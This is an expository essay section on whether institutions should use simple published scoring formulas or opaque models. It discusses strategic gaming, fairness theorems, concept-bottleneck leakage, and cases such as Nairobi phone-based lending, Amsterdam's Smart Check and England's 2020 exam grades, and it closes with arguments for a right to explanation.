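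The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution only has to be good enough for its purpose, because royalty systems already rely on samples and proxies. This is a fair point about random errors: if a society samples a few hours of radio, a songwriter who loses out one month may gain the next. But royalties based on a similarity score would consistently underpay influential tracks that don't sound like the output, and royalties based on a raw gradient score could consistently overpay the same few tracks. Attribution companies would need to show that their errors even out.

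### Deep Funding and its jury

The same problem arises in open-source software, where people can see many of the connections between projects. Deep Funding, a scheme promoted by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, divides money among software projects according to how much each contributed to others. Anyone can enter a model that assigns all the shares. Human jurors judge a small sample of the comparisons, for instance by saying which of two projects was more valuable and by what factor, and the organisers favour the models that agree best with the jury.

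Jurors are a sensible choice here because removal scores exaggerate contributions when projects depend on each other. If a program needs two libraries and fails without either, removing one destroys all the program's value, so each library gets a removal score of 1. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each. The duplicate songs had the opposite problem, with removal scores making both contributors look nearly worthless. Still, jurors give opinions about value, and a model can predict those opinions well without measuring influence.

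An entrant could use a simple formula, such as dividing money among libraries in proportion to how many other projects use each one. Boosted trees could combine dozens of such counts. A graph network, a neural network that passes information between connected projects, could also account for what a library's own dependencies contribute. Only the simple formula would give a library's maintainers a number they could recompute.

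Disagreement among jurors limits how much the extra complexity can gain. A natural way to score an entry is

error = (log of the model's ratio − log of the juror's ratio)²

Suppose one juror thinks library A is six times as valuable as library B, and another thinks it is half as valuable. A model that answers "three times" has an average error of 1.85. The best possible answer, about 1.7 times, still has an average error of 1.54, so most of the model's error comes from the jurors' disagreement. With few votes, a graph network could beat a simple formula by luck. Having several jurors judge the same pairs would show how much they disagree, and whether a more complex entry's lead is big enough to justify paying people by a calculation they can't follow.

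## Does a simple published formula invite gaming or treat people unfairly?

Publishing a formula shows people which inputs to change. In an experiment in Kenya, disclosure made a standard formula's errors 23% larger, while a formula designed to withstand gaming lost much less accuracy. Simple formulas can also treat people unfairly, often because they leave out information that would have helped someone from a disadvantaged group. But a deep network can lack the same information, and keeping a formula secret doesn't stop people from trying to game it.

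### Raising a score without becoming more reliable

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between a jury and a contestant. The jury announces a rule, and the contestant then alters their inputs, at some cost, to get a better result. The jury wants a rule that will still judge contestants correctly by their original inputs. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) writes the contestant's payoff as

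payoff = [f(x′) − f(x)] − λ × c(x, x′)

where x stands for the original inputs, x′ for the altered ones, f for the rule and c for the cost of the change. The number λ says how much the cost matters to the person. If the payoff is positive, the change is worth making.

The invented news source with a score of 74 could do this easily. Suppose fact-checkers checked all 100 claims it published last month and found 80 accurate. If it adds 300 trivial true claims, such as tide times and football results, 380 of its 400 claims will be accurate. Its share of accurate claims rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and its score to 50 + 10 + 28.5 − 10 = 78.5, although readers still see the same 20 false claims. If each trivial claim costs €3 to write and each extra point brings in €1,000 of advertising, the source spends €900 to earn €4,500.

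Sources that don't cheat can suffer too. Say an advertiser buys space only from sources that score at least 75. Once it notices the padding, it may raise the minimum to 79, and an honest source with a score of 76 must then start padding or lose the advertising. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the effort or expense it takes deserving people to get the result they deserve.

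In theory, the jury can anticipate all this when it chooses the rule. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to do so for some kinds of cost, but proved that finding even a roughly optimal rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* that the cost of gaming can also change, because it depends on earlier decisions. For example, a publisher that has built software to produce tide times can pad next year's score almost for free.

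### A field experiment in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured what is lost by publishing a formula, using real people and money. Their app recorded how about 1,500 Kenyans used their phones, imitating lending apps that use such data to score borrowers. In the first stage, the app paid people to change one behaviour at a time, for instance 12 shillings for every call they received, which showed how easy each behaviour was to fake. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during the working day.

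In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner or an intelligent person. Only some participants saw the formula. One formula they saw, given in the paper's 2026 online appendix, started at 200 shillings, subtracted 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, and added 5 for every 10 calls made. Someone who sent 40 texts, had 20 evening texts and made 60 calls would get 200 − 4 − 2 + 30 = 224 shillings.

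The researchers compared a standard formula, fitted to people's normal behaviour, with a "strategy-robust" one. To fit the second, they assumed that people would respond to a published weight like this:

new behaviour = normal behaviour + weight ÷ cost of faking

An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives the numbers for income. The standard formula subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the cost of faking the text count was 0.035, so a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust formula cut the penalty to 0.107 cents, so that person would send only about 3 fewer. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

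Gaming makes the formula rank people incorrectly because some people are better at it than others. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the ranking would still be correct. But a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming twice as easy as one at the 10th. A published formula can therefore partly reward skill at gaming, which is unfair to people who lack the time or technical knowledge to do it.

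Publication made the standard formula 23% less accurate and the robust formula only 9.3% less accurate. With a standard error of 4.2 points, the robust formula's true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The comparison also makes the robust formula look slightly better than it was, because the researchers measured both losses from the standard formula's error when secret. In the 2020 version, the standard formula's typical error was $4.00 when secret and $4.93 when published. The robust formula's error rose 13%, from $3.80 when secret to $4.31 when published.

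Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income between participants. Both formulas had at most three inputs, partly so that people could read them on small screens. So the experiment shows that a designer can make a simple formula harder to game, but not whether a complex model would have done better.

### Does secrecy help?

People try to game secret rules too, and they often guess wrong. About 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour among participants in Nairobi went against what the formula rewarded when they didn't know it, while about 75% went in the rewarded direction when they could see it. Many of these estimates were too imprecise to rely on individually, but even random changes in behaviour can make a score less accurate.

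*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) showed in theory that an institution can make less accurate decisions by keeping its rule secret than by publishing it. This can happen when the institution has adjusted the rule to account for gaming and people don't know about the adjustment. In the advertising example, a reliable source with 76 points might easily reach 79 by correcting an old error. If the advertiser keeps the new bar secret, the source does nothing and the advertiser wrongly rejects it. In Nairobi, however, the secret formulas had smaller errors than the published ones, so people's bad guesses caused less error than informed gaming.

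Institutions that keep a rule secret often retrain it as people learn to game it. The 2020 version of the Kenyan paper simulates this with an example chosen to show how badly retraining can go. Retraining on all past data took about a thousand rounds, with people adapting each time, to get close to the accuracy that the robust method reached at once. With retraining on only the latest round, the rule kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the easily faked input.

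A deep network's rule is harder to guess, but people can game a model without understanding it. Companies spend millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rise in search rankings, even though the ranking formulas are secret. A 2023 version of the Kenyan study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reports that several digital lenders restricted lending after borrowers learned which behaviours raised their limits. A publisher could likewise submit ten versions of an article to a scoring network and keep the highest-scoring one, without knowing why it scored best.

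A network may resist gaming better if it uses information that is harder to fake. For example, a network that reads whole articles might give no credit for tide times. But a simple formula can also use inputs that are hard to fake. In the Kenyan data, how much a person's texting varied from day to day was much harder to manipulate than the number of texts, and a points table could include it as one line. A points table is also easier to fix when people find a weakness. Publishing code creates risks too, since coordinated groups can fake agreement in Community Notes.

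### When changing an input is a good thing

The news source could also raise its score from 74 to 84 by correcting its two errors. That 10-point gain is larger than the one it got from 300 trivial claims, and readers would benefit. A published formula encourages both kinds of change, so the designer needs to check whether people can raise an input without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

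It isn't always clear whether people are gaming a score or improving what it measures. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives the example of students who prepare for the SAT, an American university entrance test, or take it several times, and assumes that neither changes their real qualifications. Retaking the test until they get a lucky score fits that assumption, but studying for it may teach them some mathematics.

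An institution could use only inputs that cause the outcome, such as whether a news source corrects its errors. The 2023 version of the Kenyan study notes that this can lead to real improvement but can also make predictions less accurate, because many good predictors aren't causes. High earners in Nairobi made more calls, but making more calls won't raise anyone's income. An institution that only wants to predict income therefore has a reason to use call counts, but one that publishes its formula as advice on how to do better shouldn't use them.

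Inputs that nobody can change, such as age at first arrest, are the hardest to game. But people cannot improve a score that consists entirely of such facts. Louisiana's TIGER score has this problem, and so did England's 2020 exam grades.

### A theorem about simple rules and disadvantage

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying an admission rule can lower both the average quality of the people admitted ("efficiency") and the share who come from a disadvantaged group ("equity"). Some people expect simple rules to be fairer because everyone can check them, but a rule that is easy to check can still have these effects.

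In the model, applicants with the same features have the same true value whatever their group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the best features. A simple rule ignores some features, puts everyone who matches on the rest into one cell, and gives them all the cell's average value. Small decision trees and rules that drop some inputs both work this way.

Their small example has two yes-or-no features, and applicants are highly productive only if they have both. Here it is with round numbers. There are 500 applicants in each group. In the advantaged group, 450 have the first feature and 360 have both. In the disadvantaged group, 50 have the first and 10 have both. With 100 places to fill, and random choice between applicants who tie, the average results are:

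| Rule | Have both features | From the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first feature | 74 | 10 |
| The same, but first admits the 10 disadvantaged applicants with both | 76 | 17 |
| Uses the first feature and prefers the advantaged group | 80 | 0 |
| Uses both features and ignores group | 100 | 3 |

The second rule is better than the first in both efficiency and equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that there is always a rule of this sort that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places. Ignoring the second feature hurts the 10 strong disadvantaged applicants, because they can't show how they differ from the other 40 in their group who have only the first feature.

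The third rule illustrates their other theorem. Suppose an institution sees only the first feature. An advantaged applicant with that feature has an 80% chance of also having the second, while a disadvantaged one has only a 20% chance. An institution that cares only about efficiency then gains by discriminating. If it could see both features, knowing a person's group would add no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to an experiment on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. After the laws took effect, racial gaps in callbacks grew, perhaps because employers used race as a substitute for the missing information.

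The last row shows why the theorem isn't a general argument for complex models. The rule that uses all the information and ignores group admits only 3 disadvantaged applicants, fewer than the crude rule. The second rule improves on the crude rule in both respects only by treating people with identical features differently because of their group. That may be illegal if the group is a race, though institutions often do it for applicants from poor areas. The second rule is also easy to read, and it counts as complex only under the paper's definition, because it puts together people who don't share a fixed set of features.

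The theorem can fail if group membership affects the true value, or if the ignored feature doesn't affect it. The disadvantage must also be consistent, meaning that the better the features, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the other among people who have them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average for the disadvantaged group isn't enough.

A more general version of the theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives people with different true values the same score, as long as that score is their average true value. This can include a well-calibrated points table or a deep network that lacks an important input, since the network can't separate people who differ only in that input. A college that stops reading admission essays can no longer identify disadvantaged students with excellent essays, whichever model ranks the applicants. The unfairness comes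 from discarding information, and a long list of readable inputs may discard less than a network with few inputs.

### Readable rules for some people only

An institution might try to keep most of a complex model's accuracy by using readable rules for easy cases and an opaque model for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reproduces such a hybrid for predicting reoffending. Three rules cover people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, those aged 30 or over with one to three, and those aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest decides everyone else's case. None of the rules covers people under 24, so they never get a decision they can read.

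The researchers measured the gap between the group that got a readable rule most often and the group that got one least often. If the rules cover 70% of women and 40% of men, the gap is 30 points. They trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods on data about American defendants, incomes and employment. Gaps were largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people, and in several cases they came close to 100 points. With one method, black defendants tended to get a readable rule less often than others.

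Equally accurate hybrids also differed in which individuals got a readable rule. Someone might have to contest a random forest's prediction instead of a readable rule only because of which hybrid the developer happened to train.

The researchers reduced the gap between groups by changing two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a gap above 5 points in the training data. Gaps on new cases fell sharply, accuracy barely changed, and the lists of rules grew only slightly. The predictions themselves often became fairer too, but equally good models still disagreed about individuals. An institution with a single readable model has neither problem, because it applies the same rule to everyone.

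### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair and readable model, called Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or mistakes. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in 2025. The city used an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that came close to the best models on credit data. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represented welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

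The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality wasn't an input. The developers gave some past cases more weight, and the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones who needed investigating. The city dropped the model that November.

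Even with a readable model, the city couldn't tell which group would suffer more mistakes without a trial. The same trial would have exposed the bias of a deep network. The failure doesn't show that the model was too simple, because nobody ran a more complex one on the same applications, and 3,400 past cases is little data for a deep network. The past investigations may also have been a poor guide, since they covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate. Amsterdam's experience is a good reason to test readable models as strictly as opaque ones.

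### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic cancelled school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to award grades without them. It asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject from best to worst. Ofqual expected the estimates to be too generous, so for larger classes it used only the ranking. A formula decided how many pupils at each school would get each grade:

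share of pupils with a grade = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got that grade. The other terms adjust for whether this year's pupils are stronger. q is the share that national data predict from their earlier exam results, p is the same prediction for the school's earlier pupils, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had. If c is 0.10, r is 0.8, q is 0.20 and p is 0.15, the share is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. In a class of 50, the top seven in the teachers' ranking would get that grade, before some final adjustments.

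Ofqual published the method in a report of more than 300 pages on 13 August, the day pupils received their A-level results. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. An excellent pupil could find it almost impossible to get the top grade at a school where nobody had recently earned it. For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' estimates instead, because the results of a few past pupils could not reliably predict grades. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of top grades rose more than state schools' did. Pupils protested, and after four days the government let them keep the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade.

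The central formula was short enough to check by hand, and publishing it helped people explain what was wrong with it. Pupils could object that other people's results at the same school had limited their own grades, even if they didn't understand every term. They couldn't fix this by finding a wrong input or working harder, because the exams had been cancelled and the ranking had already been submitted. A deep network trained on the same school records could have given them the same grades, and its designers could have hidden the reason more easily.

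The formula was also hard to game, because no teacher could change the school's past results. Using the teachers' estimates removed that protection, and the proportion of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Ofqual had been right to expect generous estimates. But it had protected the national pattern of grades by largely ignoring evidence about individual pupils, and the public rejected that approach once people could see how it affected them.

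## Can a neural network do the reading and a simple formula the scoring?

A neural network can turn an essay or an X-ray into a short list of named features, and a readable formula can then add them up. On school exam answers, one such system came fairly close to the best opaque scorers. But the formula only makes sense if each feature means what its name suggests, and a network can encode other information in a feature. Another compromise is to use readable rules for the clear cases and leave the rest to people or an opaque model.

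### Marking an answer about pandas and pythons

Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, describe AnalyticScore, which marks written answers of one to five sentences. One exam question asks how pandas are similar to koalas and how both differ from pythons. A real student wrote that pandas and koalas are both specialists, since pandas eat "almost nothing but bamboo" and koalas almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, while pythons are generalists. AnalyticScore would mark this answer in three steps:

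1. Before any marking, a language model reads 1,000 students' answers and lists 15 short claims that many of them make, such as "Pythons are generalists."
2. A language model compares the new answer with each claim. It gives a 2 if the answer makes the claim directly, a 1 if the answer makes only the main parts of it, and a 0 otherwise, even if the answer seems to imply the claim. The program repeats the question until one rating has come up three times.
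3. A formula adds up a weight for each rating and turns the total into a mark.

The formula is ordinal logistic regression, a version of logistic regression for results that come in order, such as 0, 1 or 2 marks. Each claim has three weights, one for each possible rating, and the mark depends on which cut-offs the total reaches. A computer learns the weights and cut-offs from answers that people have already marked. With only four claims and invented weights, the calculation for the panda answer might be:

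| Claim | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pandas eat mostly bamboo | 2 | +0.8 |
| Koalas eat mostly eucalyptus | 2 | +0.7 |
| Pythons are generalists | 2 | +1.1 |
| Pythons can live in many habitats | 0 | −0.5 |

The total is 2.1. If one mark requires 0.6 and two marks require 2.4, the student gets one mark. The student could argue that "generalists" already covers living in many habitats. If a teacher agreed and changed the last rating to a 1, which has a weight of 0, the total would rise to 2.6 and the student would get the second mark.

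Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on about 5,200 answers to ten questions from American schools. They measured agreement with human marks on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and where an error of two marks counts four times as much as an error of one:

| Scorer | All questions | Science | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Best opaque model | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
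| AnalyticScore | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1, giving the mark directly | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The best opaque model was a language model trained on marked answers and given the marking guide. AnalyticScore trails it by 0.06, but both trail human markers by much more. A school would therefore lose more accuracy by automating its marking than by choosing the readable system over the opaque one. The language models tested are now old, and nobody has repeated the comparison with current ones.

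AnalyticScore did worst on literature, which had only two questions. One asked for a character trait and evidence for it, but a sum of separate ratings can't show whether the evidence supports the trait. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with a more complex procedure that people could still follow step by step.

At least one large test already restricts its language models in a similar way. According to *Inside the Scorer* (2026), the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into parts and lets each feature from a language model affect only one of them.

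### Features that carry more than their names suggest

AnalyticScore resembles an older design called a concept bottleneck model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to find ten features in knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. A second model then graded the arthritis from those features alone. The typical error in these grades was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best concept bottleneck model named the wrong species 20% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The second model isn't always readable, since for the X-rays it was a small neural network.

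A doctor who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that feature and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced the network's values for two features with radiologists' values, the typical error in the grade fell to about 0.3. But in a version trained mainly to get the final grade right, correcting the features made the grades slightly worse, because that version had learned to use values that no longer meant what their labels suggested.

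In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both features was always "no", so the model should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. The network had expressed each feature as a probability, and a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the probabilities revealed a lot about which digit it was, a problem researchers call leakage.

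Leakage can bring in a fact that isn't on the list. In another experiment, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the model had features for only two. Someone who knew the true values of those two could reach an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its two features also carried information about the third.

A public score could have the same fault. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a news source has a corrections policy, and a formula multiplies it by 10 points. Two sources have no policy, but the network gives one a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.30 because its site looks like a big newspaper's. The second source gets 2.5 more points than the first for its appearance, under the heading "corrections policy".

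Rounding each feature to yes or no removes much of the leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy on tasks with uninformative features back down to about 50%. AnalyticScore's three fixed ratings should help for the same reason. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can together carry more information than people expect.

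*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of features are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only those features will often be less accurate. On this view, leakage is harmless if correcting the features still improves the predictions. That may be enough for a radiologist, who can also look at the X-ray. It is less satisfactory for a pupil or a borrower, because part of their score would depend on something they can't see or dispute. An institution that finds leakage could instead try to identify the missing features and add them to the list.

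Low measured leakage doesn't prove that the named features determine the score. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one design because that design predicted the result from the image rather than from its named features.

### FLAME and the prison-diversion programme

AnalyticScore looks for claims in the student's answer, while a system called FLAME infers things about people that nobody has recorded. Li, Shi and Ward tested FLAME in *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2024), using data from an Illinois programme that offers people convicted of minor offences community support instead of prison. The programme records facts such as employment, education and housing, but case managers also use their experience to guess what help a person needs.

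To imitate them, the researchers used expert advice and existing risk formulas to write 40 examples of reasoning from a person's record to a conclusion. They used a language model to turn these into 3,000 training examples, trained GPT-3.5 on them, and then had it draw conclusions about new people.

In the first test, FLAME predicted each person's risk level correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 45 to 60% for conventional models, according to Chicago Booth Review's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines*. FLAME was predicting the risk level already in the programme's records, although the article describes the task as assessing the risk that someone would reoffend. The 75% therefore doesn't measure how well FLAME would predict who goes on to commit a crime.

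The instructions to the language model also contained something close to a points table. The table adds a point for unstable employment, a point for a drug problem and another if the drug is heroin, and 0.3 for being male. Several lines end with "Adjust score if needed". Li and colleagues compared FLAME with logistic regression, tree ensembles and a neural network, but not with this table on its own. If the table were nearly as accurate as FLAME, the programme could print it and do without the language model. If FLAME were accurate mainly because of the adjustments, its accuracy would depend on a step that people can't recompute.

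In the second test, FLAME inferred which kinds of support each person needed, such as drug treatment or education. The researchers report that adding these features to conventional models improved predictions of whether people would complete the programme. They also used hospital records to infer how much social support patients had, and used that to predict where patients would go after discharge. The new feature raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 65.2% to 71.2% and of boosted trees from 64.8% to 75.6%, so logistic regression, the more readable model, gained less.

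Better predictions don't show that the inferred features are true. The programme has no record of what support people really needed, so the researchers couldn't check that feature directly. In one sample chain of reasoning, a person is judged to lack positive social support partly because they are single and live in a high-crime area. Someone with devoted parents could easily refute this, but only if the programme told them about it. Kim and colleagues would rule out such a feature because they require every feature to be something people can point to in the student's work.

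The language model's general knowledge can be wrong too. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to describe 50 American zip codes from memory, it got 17 wrong. It put the median household income of one Indiana town at $200,000, when the real figure was $72,280. FLAME therefore uses public data about neighbourhoods, which avoids such errors, but inferences about a particular resident can still be wrong.

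### Readable rules for clear cases

An October 2026 study of donated kidneys tried the other compromise. In the United States, patients get kidney offers in ranked order. The kidney deteriorates while people turn it down, and in 2023 nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from dead donors were never transplanted. The organisation placing a kidney can go out of order to find someone who will take it, but then passes over patients higher on the list.

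In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance p that someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated offering a kidney out of order unnecessarily as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in order. The expected loss is then 1 − p for keeping the order and 0.5 × p for leaving it, so keeping the order is better when p is above 2/3.

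They used a decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule has a range for p, calculated from past kidneys. One rule for low-quality kidneys has a range of about 2% to 6%, so it clearly recommends leaving the order. A branch of the tree with a range of 49% to 71% recommends nothing, because 2/3 lies inside the range. The system acts if the tree and the rule set agree, or if only one of them makes a recommendation. Otherwise it defers the kidney to someone else. On 21,574 kidneys, the results were:

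| Who makes a recommendation | Kidneys | Readable rules correct | Boosted trees correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rule set, in agreement | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Tree only | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Rule set only | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or they conflict (deferred) | 1,393 | – | 70.4% |

The readable rules decided 93.5% of the kidneys and deferred the rest, which the researchers gave to boosted trees as a stand-in for human experts. The average cost of the whole system's decisions was 9.1% higher than if boosted trees had decided everything. Nobody has measured how well people would do on the deferred kidneys.

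When the tree and the rule set agreed, readability reduced accuracy very little. When only the tree made a recommendation, it was right slightly more than half the time. An institution could refer every kidney on which the two did not agree to experts, but the rules would then settle only 79% of cases, and experts would have to decide 4,453 instead of 1,393.

The deferred kidneys are mostly of middling quality, and a score for people would probably leave out borderline cases too. If an opaque model decides those cases, the people with the most reason to contest a decision will have little explanation to examine, and some groups may get readable rules less often than others. If humans decide, they can introduce new errors. In simulations of admissions to the Illinois programme, Chicago Booth Review reports, human review helped most in uncertain cases. But when a reviewer correctly rejected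 someone the algorithm had admitted, the freed place could go to the wrong person, because the algorithm's ranking of everyone else might also be wrong.

Experts can also review the rules themselves. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, asking doctors about 43 and considering the opposite decision for eight. Six of the eight concern kidneys with acute injury, which recent studies suggest can still do well after a transplant. Doctors would need to confirm this, since the agent chose the research itself. Doctors could read all 113 rules, though that is too many for most patients.

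### Checking the features

Publishing AnalyticScore's weights would let a student check the sum, but a machine would still have made the ratings. The student also needs to see their own answer, each rating, and the definitions of a 2, a 1 and a 0, and needs someone with authority to correct a wrong rating. *EssayCBM* (2025) gives teachers a screen where they can change a feature and see the new grade immediately, but students would need a way to ask for such a change.

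Institutions can also test the features before using them, most obviously by checking whether people give the same ratings. In a study by Kim and colleagues, seven people, including two of the researchers, rated 150 pairs of answers and claims. On the same scale as the marks, the cheaper language model's agreement with the majority was about 0.89 in science, 0.71 in informational reading and only 0.53 in literature. A small model trained for the task by the researchers reached about 0.81 in literature. Agreement was poor on the middle rating. In science, the cheaper model gave a 1 about 13% of the time and people gave it about 4% of the time, while people gave a 2 twice as often as the model did.

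Agreement with people is a limited test because people can make the same mistake. A marker who likes an essay overall may rate every part of it too high, which researchers call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied 12 language models that scored essays and found that the size of this effect varied widely. None of the models was worse than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on the same set of essays. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends asking about one feature at a time, which may help.

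The ratings should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a marking guide as a measuring instrument and checks whether its results stay the same under rewording, repeated runs and a change of language model. In *Autorubric* (2026), two language models agreed on only 78.5% of 2,793 yes-or-no judgements, and the same model was more generous in three quarters of the disagreements. A school that switched to that model could raise its pupils' marks without changing any published weight. Testers could also reword students' answers to check whether plain language gets the same ratings as polished prose.

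Finally, institutions should have people correct features by hand and measure whether the scores improve. Kim and colleagues explain how to do this with AnalyticScore but didn't test it. Corrections might not improve the scores, because the formula learned its weights from the language model's ratings, and that model often seems to give a 1 where people would give a 2. The weight for a 1 may therefore already reflect many answers that deserve a 2. If a teacher corrects one student's rating to a 2, that student may get too much credit compared with students whose ratings nobody corrected.

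Koh and colleagues found signs of this problem with the X-rays. When the second step was trained on radiologists' features instead of the network's, the model was slightly less accurate on its own but more accurate once people had corrected all the features. A school that expects appeals could have teachers rate a sample of answers and fit the formula's weights to those ratings, accepting slightly less accurate marks for students who don't appeal.

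## Is the public owed reasons it can follow, even at a cost in accuracy?

Most philosophers who think institutions must explain their scores would allow some complex models, as long as someone can give true reasons for the decisions. European and American laws on automated decisions don't require a simple model either. But an institution that can't give reasons for a score with serious consequences falls short on nearly all of these views, and it may also be breaking the law.

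### Planning and objecting

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court has Josef K. executed without ever telling him the charge or its rules. Teachers in Washington, D.C., faced a similar but much milder problem. The city used a secret and complex model to help decide whom to fire, and the teachers couldn't find anyone to explain it. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

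Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. This interest matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, schools and lenders.

A list of inputs often isn't enough to show people that they have grounds for complaint. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because Behm had bipolar disorder, and filed a complaint. Most people with the same information wouldn't have known they had grounds for one. Likewise, an applicant who learns that an employer looked at their credit score may not realise that the employer was using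 it to judge trustworthiness, or that it's a doubtful measure of that. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to give the reasons for a rule as well as the rule, but a printed points table gives only the rule.

The rule can be very short. Australia's government wrongly demanded that thousands of people repay welfare benefits, because a computer had spread each person's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the months when they had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without a detailed account of their own case.

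Vredenburgh doesn't always require a readable model, since an institution could decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that roughly describe how the model behaves. Vredenburgh considers such explanations cheap to provide and effective, although, like summaries built from SHAP values, they can fail for people with unusual combinations of features.

For Vredenburgh, the right to explanation forbids an opaque procedure when it imposes serious harms or controls something people are entitled to, and they have no chance to understand how to meet its rules. This would apply to parole and welfare scores. For job applications, where any one employer's decision matters less, a vaguer explanation may be enough if all applicants are equally well placed to use it.

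Vredenburgh also thinks people should get free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, applicants received notices about a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. A caseworker could also help someone with a formula too long for most people to follow, so the right to explanation doesn't require every model to fit on Rudin's index card.

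### Reasons that everyone could accept

People may understand an explanation and still reject it. Some online lenders have looked at how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with repayment. A lender could easily explain such a rule, and a refused applicant could fairly reply that bad capitalisation is no reason to deny anyone a loan.

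Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, proposes settling such disputes with "public reason", the idea from political philosophy that rules binding everyone must rest on principles all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. A bank would have to appeal to such principles to defend both the evidence behind its score and the values built into it. The same test limits which complaints count. If a landlord's scoring system stops favouring one religion, that religion's members can't object that they have lost their advantage.

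Public reason is more useful for deciding which inputs to allow than for setting their weights. Reasonable people may all accept that missed payments should count against a borrower and still disagree about whether to take off 20 points or 40. With a readable model, they can see that they disagree, but not who is right.

Binns would accept some opaque models. With a search engine, for example, knowing whether it favours popular or new results may matter more than knowing how it finds them. But if an institution can say only that a neural network produced a decision, people may conclude that the institution has, by default, failed to justify it.

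### What the powerful owe the public

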